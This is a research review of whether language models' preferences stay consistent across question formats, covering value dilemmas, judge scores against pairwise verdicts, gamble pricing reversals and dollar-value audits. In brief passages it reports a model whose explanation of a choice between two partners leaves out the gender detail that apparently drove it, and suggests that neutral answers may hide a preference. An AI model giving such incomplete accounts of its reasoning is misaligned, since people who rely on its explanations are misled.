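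The models' responses to nudges also seem to partly reflect what they assume about the user. In a follow-up with six models, telling them that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of those recommendations. No comparable assumption about the user would justify GPT-4.1 Nano's choices.

### Letting a model decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* compares the values that models endorse with those that their choices favour in dilemmas, and tests how much forcing a choice affects this comparison. The researchers gave 24 models two extra answers, one for an equal preference and one for "it depends", and left these neutral answers out when they ranked the values.

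They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
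| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers attribute the rise in the second row to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences, which leaves a ranking that reflects the strong ones. Between 48% and 100% of the answers about values were neutral, depending on the model.

Wording may also have contributed. One of the original forced-choice questions asks which value is "more important to uphold". With neutral answers, all five versions of the question ask which value should take priority or which response is preferable when the two values conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma. If the forced-choice test kept the original wording, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new answers from that of the new questions.

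A simpler explanation for the collapse in the third row is that neutral answers leave few choices to compare. Suppose 100 dilemmas set privacy against truthfulness, and a model forced to choose favours privacy in 60. When it can give a neutral answer, it does so in 95 and favours truthfulness in four of the other five. Its ranking of the two values has now reversed because of five answers. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly every dilemma. A low correlation in these conditions is weak evidence of whether a model acts on the values it endorses.

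The answer format also affects whether more capable models appear more consistent. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, agreement between the rankings had a correlation of 0.58 with capability when only the value questions allowed neutral answers. When every question forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and not statistically significant.

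The position of a neutral answer can also affect how often a model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of three answers is "unknown". The model abstained 92.6% of the time when that answer came first and about 95.3% when it came second or third. Individual questions changed more than these averages show, with 7.8% switching between an answer and an abstention when the position changed. *Mind the Gap* swapped the two values but always listed the neutral answers last, so its neutrality rates could differ somewhat if those answers were listed elsewhere.

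The researchers also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This did not reliably help, and it reduced agreement for the Claude models.

### General principles and concrete cases

The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* involve 16 broad values, and several values can support the same action. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used a more direct comparison. They wrote 23 general questions about principles and matched each with several concrete scenarios. They rephrased every general question in ten ways and measured how often the model endorsed the principle. The deviation is the difference between that frequency and the frequency with which the model followed the principle in the scenarios:

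D = |P(follows the principle in scenarios) − P(endorses the principle in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten phrasings but follows it in half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's average was highest for questions about reciprocity, at 0.62, and lowest for those about equality and fairness, at 0.20.

Part of this is noise, because absolute differences cannot be negative and so do not cancel out when averaged. A model that answered at random, with ten answers of each kind, would have an average D of about 0.18. The averages are about twice that, so noise of this size would not account for all of the deviation.

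Whether the rest shows inconsistency depends on the question. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to make an autonomous car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from utilitarianism, which would still favour saving five. But the general question mentioned only one death, and a person could accept sacrificing one to save five and reject sacrificing two without contradiction.

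The questions in another comparison do not test the same preference. The general question is whether people value looks above financial success in a partner, and GPT-4.1 answered yes. In the scenarios, the model plays a person choosing between two partners. It chose the more attractive one as Peter and the one with the higher income as Kate. Kate's choice does not contradict the model's answer about people in general.

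The difference between the answers for Peter and Kate is more informative, because the two scenarios differ only in the people's names and genders. When the researchers asked the model to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender. A written explanation may therefore omit the detail that changed the answer.

Gu and colleagues had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because, on average, 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though they had asked it to choose. It did choose in many of the concrete scenarios. They suspect that it was trained to avoid committing to principles, in which case a neutral answer could hide a preference.

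### Scores and pairwise verdicts

A language model that judges texts can score each one separately or compare two and pick the better one. The two methods can give different results because scores come in whole numbers. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving text A a 4 and a 40% chance of giving it a 5, for an average of 4.4. For text B, the chances are 90% and 10%, for an average of 4.1. The most likely score for both is 4, but the judge might still pick A every time in a direct comparison.

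*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge model's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its pairwise verdicts. The rate was 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. Conflicts included outright reversals, cases where the judge picked a winner between texts with equal scores, and cases where it declared a tie between texts with different scores.

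Position bias can produce ties in pairwise verdicts. Wang and colleagues asked for a verdict on each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two answers disagreed. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates of about 24% to 45% for comparisons of search results, and attributes them to verdicts that changed with the order. A judge that always picked the first text would tie on every pair, which would conflict with its own scores whenever it scored the two texts differently.

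When Wang and colleagues used a finer, 100-point scale and took the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, the rate of conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. So rounding explains part of the disagreement, but apparently less of it for GPT-4o.

Random variation can produce conflicts as well. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times on the same texts with the same prompts. They measured each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8:

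| Judge | Is a summary accurate? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversation pairs. A judge that varies this much will sometimes contradict its scores by chance, so a comparison between formats needs repeated answers in both. Taking the majority verdict from three runs also made all three judges 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate on the summaries. Turning off random sampling made them slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling on.

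In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini acted as judges of two good answers to each of 29 questions. Each model compared the two answers 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yet on at least half of the questions, a judge gave the same verdict in 94% or more of its comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise questions can produce a winner even when the judge's preference is weak or nonexistent.

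Such consistent verdicts could equally mean that the scores missed a real difference. They could also come from position bias, because Yagubyan uses "A" both for one particular answer and for whichever answer came first. The order was random, so the consistent verdicts are evidence of a preference only if "A" means a particular answer.

Yagubyan also reworded the prompt for ten of the questions without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). The answers were deliberately close in quality, so changes would probably be less common for typical pairs.

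A reference judgment can help show whether a preference between two texts with tied scores is meaningful. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, it declared a tie for only 3.9% of the pairs.

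In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and it agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. Arbitrary preferences would have matched the labels about half the time, so for most of these pairs GPT-5 could detect a difference in quality that the scores did not show.

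*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes an even clearer case in models that judge speech. One judge gave identical scores to recordings with and without added silence about 85% of the time, but preferred the version with silence in only 6.9% of direct comparisons. Elsewhere in the study, two judges' scores and verdicts on the same items had correlations of only 0.14 and 0.10. Prices can also disagree with choices, even though they aren't limited to a fixed scale.

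### Telling a forced opinion from a real one

Many of these inconsistencies could arise because the model has to answer even when it has no opinion, in which case small details such as order or wording would settle the choice. The shopping results fit this explanation, since order mattered to more models when the products had equal ratings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also fits, as it links the inconsistency of judges to how close the two texts are in quality. It adds that the comparisons behind most of the inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking.

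A model may give a neutral answer because it has no preference or to avoid a sensitive question. An experimenter can test for this by asking about the same pair with and without a neutral answer, and repeating the forced version in both orders and several wordings. Forced choices that split evenly or follow the position of the options give no evidence of a preference, but if the model keeps choosing the same option, it has a preference that the neutral answer didn't show. *Mind the Gap* compares whole rankings, so it can't show which of these happened for a particular pair of values.

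An experimenter can check a model's forced choices against an independent standard when one exists, as Landesberg did. Factual questions and texts with human ratings have such a standard, but a choice between privacy and truthfulness does not.

Another test is to improve one option slightly. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, an offer of $3,100 should make it choose the money in both orders. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose by position at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. It may be exactly indifferent at $3,000, or it may choose by position over a range of several thousand dollars. Raising the offer in small steps would show how wide that range is.

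## Choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher

More than fifty years ago, psychologists used pairs of gambles to show that people's prices can contradict their choices. In each pair, one gamble offered a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a large win. People often chose the first but put a higher price on the second. The model that sorted the sales leads showed the same pattern.

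### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one gamble from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money was at stake. Some gambles appeared in two pairs, so the published results cover only six pairs with no gambles in common, but the other six gave almost the same results. A second experiment asked 66 students for buying prices instead, with 49 new pairs. In a third, 14 students named selling prices and played for real money. The table shows how often each combination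 of answers occurred:

| | Selling prices | Buying prices | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble and priced it higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Chose the safer gamble but priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safer gamble higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chose the long shot and priced it higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

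In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer gamble. They did not seem indifferent between the two gambles. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safer gamble at 3.10 on average when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

Buying prices produced fewer reversals of the expected kind than selling prices did. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the gambles' average payoffs, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below. The two experiments also used different gambles, so asking for buying prices may not explain the whole difference. Selling prices are the stricter test because utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices. A buyer who wins keeps the prize minus the price, so the buyer is valuing different sums of money from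 someone who chooses a gamble.

The third experiment gave students a reason to name honest prices. After a student named a price for a gamble, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to get a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the gamble for the counteroffer. Otherwise, the student played the gamble. Suppose a gamble is worth 400 points to a student who asks for 550. If the counteroffer is 500, the student misses a chance to sell the gamble for 100 points more than it is worth. Asking for too little can force a sale at a loss, so the best price to name is exactly what the gamble is worth to the student.

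An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how stable a reversal can be. A student chose between a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. Both gambles were worth about 385 points on average. He chose the safer gamble all three times but always priced it lower, at 400 points, compared with 500, 650 and 550 for the other gamble.

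The experimenter could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safer gamble, which he prefers, and then buying the safer gamble back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either gamble, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trading scheme, and two refused to change anything.

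*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) reported the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The pattern also appeared with gambles that lose money on average. The economists Grether and Plott confirmed the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and it survived their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott also observed that real incentives made reversals more common, although later economists have questioned the measure behind that claim. In 1996, Cox and Grether reduced reversals by having people price the gambles in markets.

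### Why careless answers are not enough

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could explain the reversals. They assumed that a person truly prefers one gamble but sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the chance that a person truly prefers the safer gamble, the four percentages in each column of the table are enough to work out p(1 − p). The result was between 0.27 and 0.32 in all three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't be higher than 0.25, so no error rates fit the data. Even at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches that maximum, errors would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, whereas the first experiment found 42.5% of one kind and 3.1% of the other.

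### Explanations for the human reversals

Scale compatibility is the idea that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. In the first table, the full adjustment is from $4 to $3.95 for the safer gamble and from $16 to $3.94 for the long shot. Someone who makes three quarters of each adjustment would price the safer gamble at $3.96 and the long shot at $6.95.

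The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer gamble's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). People chose the safer gamble 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss and 34% of the time when the long shot had the smaller loss, but the size of the losses had no comparable effect on prices.

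The two tasks also differ in that a choice shows both gambles side by side, while a price question shows only one. One student said that the long shot's worth changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* examines a related effect, in which the other options on offer affect people's choices more than the prices they state. Asking for both prices in one question would help separate the effect of using money as a unit from the effect of seeing a gamble alone.

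Reversals could also come from intransitive preferences. A person might price both gambles accurately and still choose the one with the lower price. To distinguish this from a pricing error, a researcher can offer a sure sum between the two prices. The student in the transcript asked for 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safer gamble. Suppose he were offered 475 points for certain. If he preferred the long shot to 475 points, and 475 points to the safer gamble, his choice of the safer gamble over the long shot would complete a cycle. If he preferred 475 points to the long shot, his price of 550 was too high. He can't have priced the safer gamble too low, because it never pays more than 400.

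Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that the reversal occurs mainly because people price the long shot too high, and that intransitivity cannot adequately explain it. They attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, which also explained a similar reversal with delayed payments.

That conclusion is still disputed for delayed payments. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* reports a similar number of reversals, even after allowing for variable and imprecise answers, but also finds substantial intransitivity. Its participants overvalued both options, though to different degrees. Evidence from both sides therefore supports overpricing, while intransitivity may matter more for some kinds of options than for others.

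*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses the difficulty of comparing options to explain how people value both gambles and delayed payments. In its experiments, people tended to choose the option with less risk or less delay but valued the other one more highly on average. A 33% chance of $16 is harder to compare with cash than a 99% chance of $4. If people who are unsure of a price move towards the middle of the possible range, they will overprice the 33% gamble, because the middle of its range is $8 and its average payoff is only about $5.30.

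### Gambles priced by language models

In 2026, a researcher tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. The researcher preregistered the design but describes the paper as very much a work in progress, and it has not been peer reviewed.

The experiment used 28 pairs of a safer gamble and a long shot. Some pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, and in others one gamble was modestly better on average. Eight more pairs, in which one gamble was clearly better, served as dominance checks. For each pair, a model answered three questions in separate sessions: which gamble it preferred, its selling price for the first, and its selling price for the second. One prompt format gave probabilities as decimals, another as fractions, and the third used decimals and described the gambles as things the model owned. Four models answered each question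 10 times in each format at both the lowest and highest available reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

The sessions were separate, so no choice belongs with any particular price. The author therefore calculates how often a random choice would disagree with a random pair of prices. If c is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v is the chance that its price is the higher one, then

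inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the long shot higher, and the second covers cases where it chooses the long shot but prices the safer gamble higher. Prices within 25 cents of each other count as a tie, which gives each gamble half a win.

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in eight of ten answers, so c is 0.8. It prices the safer gamble higher 30% of the time and the long shot higher 60% of the time, and the prices tie 10% of the time. Counting each tie as half, v is 0.35. The rate of choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.59.

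Random matching may exaggerate the disagreement. If the answers were matched so that they agreed as often as possible, the share that disagreed would still be

lower bound = |c − v|

which is 0.45 in the example. The least favourable matching would give 0.85.

These are the averages across the four models with probabilities as decimals:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
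| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The inconsistency rate fell for every model, most for Claude Opus 4.7 and least for GPT-5.5. It was low on the dominance checks, so the models could compare gambles when one was clearly better. But those checks are much easier than the main pairs, and they don't show how accurately the models price gambles when one is more likely to win and the other has a larger payoff.

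The author balanced the order of the gambles exactly, no model refused outright, and only nine answers were unreadable, so neither order nor missing data is a likely cause. At the highest setting, answers to the main questions averaged 452 visible tokens instead of 47. The extra text may have helped some models, but Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter.

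Much of the improvement seems to come from steadier answers. The inconsistency rate exceeds the lower bound only when both choices and prices vary from one answer to the next. Reasoning cut that excess from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6, while reducing the lower bound by only 7.1 points. It therefore removed most of the disagreement that better matching could have removed, but much less of the gap between choices and prices.

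The lower bound is somewhat too high because it includes sampling error from having only ten answers per question. If a model were undecided in both formats, c and v would still differ by about 0.16 on average. In the difference between the table's two directions, positive and negative sampling errors cancel out. This difference is the first term of the formula minus the second, or c − v, and it averages 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. The models chose the safer gamble more often than they priced it higher, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size over so many questions.

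### Ties and small preferences

A model can have a high inconsistency rate without having opposite preferences in the two formats. If its two prices always tied, v would be 0.5, and the inconsistency rate would be 50% whatever the model chose. With c at 0.8, the formula would split this into 40% in the expected direction and 10% in the other. These figures are close to the 38.9% and 9.5% at the lowest reasoning setting.

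Ties are plausible for the pairs with nearly equal average payoffs. A model could price each gamble at its average payoff and choose the safer one because the averages are so close. Most models in another experiment leaned towards safety in that situation, although GPT-4o mini did not. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a sure option and a gamble:

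| | Took the gamble when its average was higher | Took the gamble when the averages were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 57% |

Suppose a model always chooses the safer gamble and prices it 10 cents higher than the other. Its choices and prices agree, but the 25-cent rule treats the prices as tied, so the formula gives an inconsistency rate of 50%. The rule is reasonable because models may round their prices to the nearest quarter, but it can make a small, consistent preference look inconsistent.

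Ties probably don't fully explain the pattern, because the author reports that the models often valued the long shot more. The students in the first experiment of 1971 priced the safer gamble higher only 12% of the time, so their prices clearly put the two gambles in the opposite order. Reporting v for each model, with ties counted separately, would show whether the models also reverse the order or mostly give both gambles similar prices.

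### Possible causes in models

The author suggests three explanations for the results and says the experiment cannot distinguish between them. One is that models, like people, focus more on the probabilities when asked to choose and more on the payoffs when asked for a price. This fits the direction of the reversals. It would also explain why reasoning helps, since a model has to use both probabilities and payoffs to work out the average payoff. In the study by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3 4B worked out the average payoff when its reasoning was on.

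A direct test would follow the second experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic and vary the prizes and losses separately. If the explanation is right, larger prizes should affect a model's prices more than its choices. In another test, the model would answer in probabilities, such as by stating the chance of winning $10 that would be as good as each gamble. The gambles' probabilities should then affect its answers more, which should favor the safer gamble.

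Models might also overprice gambles because they are asked for selling prices. Their training texts include many sellers who ask for more than they expect to get, and models could imitate them. The 2026 experiment used only selling prices, so it can't show whether asking for buying prices would reduce the reversals in models. A reduction would suggest that models imitate sellers, but reversals would decrease only if the price of the long shot fell by more than the price of the safer gamble.

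A model might instead have several ways of responding, each consistent on its own, like the models that seem to switch between several rankings. For example, it might sometimes be cautious and sometimes go by the average payoff. If it were cautious as often when choosing as when pricing, it would prefer the safer gamble equally often in both formats, which would not explain the gap between c and v. The explanation works only if the question affects which way the model responds, so that it is cautious more often when choosing. This is hard to distinguish from a shift of attention using the answers alone.

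The third explanation is that the models recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its result. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It studies the St. Petersburg game, in which a prize keeps doubling until a coin lands heads. The average payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. The paper warns that a model may make a human-like bid in the original game but switch to calculation when a researcher alters it.

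A model is less likely to recognise the experiment from the pricing questions, because each one shows a single gamble and nothing that marks it as half of a famous pair. The choice questions look much more like the original experiment, so recall would more easily explain a preference for the safer gamble in choices than a high price for the long shot. It is also unclear whether a model that recognised the experiment would repeat the human pattern or try to avoid the mistake.

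Unfamiliar gambles would be a better test. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a way to study copying with a bias that cannot be in the training data. The researchers invent two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and tell a model that people tend to prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then offer it a choice between a sure amount and a lottery, and check whether it gives up money to get the currency that people supposedly prefer. A similar experiment could describe an invented pricing bias in the opposite direction, where people ask too much for the safer gamble. If a model's prices followed the description, copying could also explain the ordinary reversals. If the model kept overpricing the long shot, the cause would more likely be how it handles probabilities and payoffs.

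## Whether stated dollar values agree with one another

The experiments with gambles compared only the order of a model's prices with its choices. The dollar amounts can also be inconsistent with one another, even when their order stays the same.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for room A and $380 for room B. A website lists A at $250 and B at $310. The traveller would gain $50 by booking A and $70 by booking B, so B is the better offer by $20. If someone then asks the model how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, it should answer that the price would have to rise by $20. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $10, its two estimates differ by $30, and the second makes A the better offer.

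### Two checks on dollar values

Ford and colleagues used this arithmetic to audit six models. They distinguished an item, such as a hotel room, from an offer, which is an item at a listed price. They asked the models either for the highest price a customer would pay for an item or for the price change that would make two offers equally good.

They assume that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. For an item x with value U(x), the highest acceptable price v makes buying and not buying equally good:

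U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x)

Now let offer a be item x at price p, and offer b be item y at price q. If the two become equally good when the price of b rises by r, then

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

A positive r means that b is the better offer. For the two hotel rooms, r is (380 − 310) − (300 − 250), or $20.

The single-price check compares the model's direct answer with the r that its two separate maximum prices imply. In the example, the check fails by $30.

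The path check uses only questions about pairs of offers. For any third offer C, the advantage of C over A plus the advantage of B over C should equal the advantage of B over A, because the value of C cancels out. If u is the value of an offer,

[u(C) − u(A)] + [u(B) − u(C)] = u(B) − u(A)

Suppose a model answers that C is $35 better than A and that B is $15 worse than C. B should then be $20 better than A. If the model instead answers that B is $45 better than A, its answers still fit the ranking C, B, A, so there is no cycle. But the amounts are inconsistent, because they put B $45 above A and C only $35 above A, even though C is ranked above B.

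The customer descriptions are short, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, so a model might imagine a different traveller in each call. If each imagined traveller had consistent dollar values, the answers would still pass both checks, because the checks only add and subtract averages over repeated calls. Choices are different, because pooling several consistent rankings can produce a cycle. A mixture of customers could explain a failed check on dollar values only if the question affected which customer the model imagined.

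### How large the disagreements are

The six models were GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ford and colleagues wrote three customer descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. They asked every model 300 questions, 15 times each. The answers allow 48 single-price checks and 96 path checks, because each of the 48 comparisons has two paths, each through one intermediate offer.

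For each description, the researchers also looked for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers. They then simulated a perfectly consistent model with the same random variation and compared its error with the real one. Five models had larger errors than chance would explain for all nine descriptions, and Qwen did for four. The table shows the typical error that remained with the best values, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price:

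| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

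Qwen failed for the fewest descriptions but has some of the largest errors. This happens when a model's answers vary a lot from call to call, because random variation can then account for more of the error. Qwen's figures therefore overstate its lasting disagreement more than the other models' do.

Every model's errors are largest for hotels, but the hotel questions were also harder to fit. The audit covers 21 apartments, each at one rent, and 19 flights in 21 offers, so the best-fitting values can account for much of the disagreement. It covers only three hotel rooms, each offered at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so a single value per room has to account for the answers at all three prices.

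That would be difficult even for a customer who follows a simple rule, such as being willing to pay 20% more for a better room. To this customer, the better room is worth an extra $20 when the ordinary one costs $100 and an extra $200 when the ordinary one costs $1,000, so no single dollar value fits both. Some of the hotel error may therefore come from the assumption that every dollar counts the same.

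The next table shows how often the two checks failed. A check fails when the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy excludes zero. In a supported reversal, the two estimates favour opposite offers, and each is statistically clear on its own.

| Model | Path check: failures | Path check: reversals | Single-price check: failures | Single-price check: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
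| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

About 5% of checks would fail by chance, so Qwen's 6.2% failure rate on the path check is no evidence of inconsistency. A model can fail often even when its discrepancies are small. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest failure rate on the path check but the smallest error for apartments, probably because its answers vary so little that even small discrepancies are detectable.

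Reversals are much rarer than failures. Across all six models, the single-price check produced 19 reversals in 288 comparisons: 12 for flights, six for apartments and one for hotels. Yet the hotel comparisons had by far the largest discrepancies. In 37 of 72, the discrepancy was clearly at least a quarter of the average price. One hotel offer was probably often so much better than the other that even a large error did not change which one won.

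So the type of question would rarely matter for software that only has to pick the better of two offers. These figures leave out close calls, so the true rate of reversals may be somewhat higher. The type of question matters more for software that uses the dollar amounts themselves, for example to bid for a room or to add up the value of several features.

Adding up many small answers can make the error worse. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues divided a change in flight time or apartment size into progressively smaller steps. Depending on the model, the average discrepancy was between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price with two steps, and between 10.5% and 36.2% with 16. Rounding could produce this pattern. If each of 16 small time savings is worth $6 and the model answers $10 every time, the total is $160 instead of $96. The test covers only four paths, so it does not show how quickly errors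 grow in general.

### Customers who would fail the checks

A customer with a fixed budget could fail the single-price check without being inconsistent. Someone who can spend at most $400 would give $400 as the most they would pay for a room worth $500 and for a room worth $900. Those answers imply that the rooms are equally good, but the customer would prefer the second in a direct comparison. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about money excludes binding budgets.

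The highest price a customer would pay may also depend on what else is for sale. Few people would pay $380 for a room if an equally good one next door cost $310. A model that takes this into account would give prices close to market rates, while its direct comparisons could still follow the customer's tastes. Budgets and market rates mainly affect questions about a single item, which may be one reason every model failed the single-price check more often than the path check.

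The audit also used only one wording for each type of question, which could partly explain the gap between the two types. In questions about pairs, the model could also give its answer the wrong sign. If its valuation implies that B could cost $20 more but it answers −$20, the error would produce a reversal. The researchers tried five wordings in advance and chose one that made the sign clear and gave readable answers, without considering which wording produced the fewest discrepancies.

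There is no human comparison, and people might fail the same checks. The evidence on how people value gambles is mixed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) found that most earlier gaps between choices and valuations were compatible with stable preferences, but they often rejected stability when they used richer data on individuals.

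### A stated maximum against a vote

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) compared the models' prices with yes-or-no answers, which Ford and colleagues did not do. The comparison relied on a survey that Vossler and colleagues had used in 2023 to measure what American households would pay for cleaner water. The models advised a household on whether to support a policy that would cost it a certain amount in tax each year for five years.

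In the main experiment, six models voted yes or no at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, ten times at each level. The policy's value is the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes are yes. In an earlier round, four of the models stated the highest acceptable tax directly.

Asking for the highest acceptable tax and asking for a vote at a set tax gave very different values for the smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5's median stated maximum ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. But it voted yes at $3,000 every time, even though the household in the voting questions earned less ($75,000 instead of $100,000). GPT-4o mini's stated maximums ranged from $400 to $1,200, yet 87% of its votes at $3,000 were yes.

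These votes may be a poor measure of how much the models value the policy, because a model that tends to answer yes would support it at any tax. Alexander and Kling did not test for this by swapping the order of the two answers or varying the wording. The stated maximums were not reliable either. When the models could reason before naming a figure, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high as when it gave only a dollar amount, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high.

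Votes can also contradict one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that one improvement was worth $1,620 a year to a household if it covered only the local watershed (the area that drains into the local waters), but $919 if it covered a much larger region that includes that watershed. The larger project delivers everything the smaller one does, so it should be worth at least as much.

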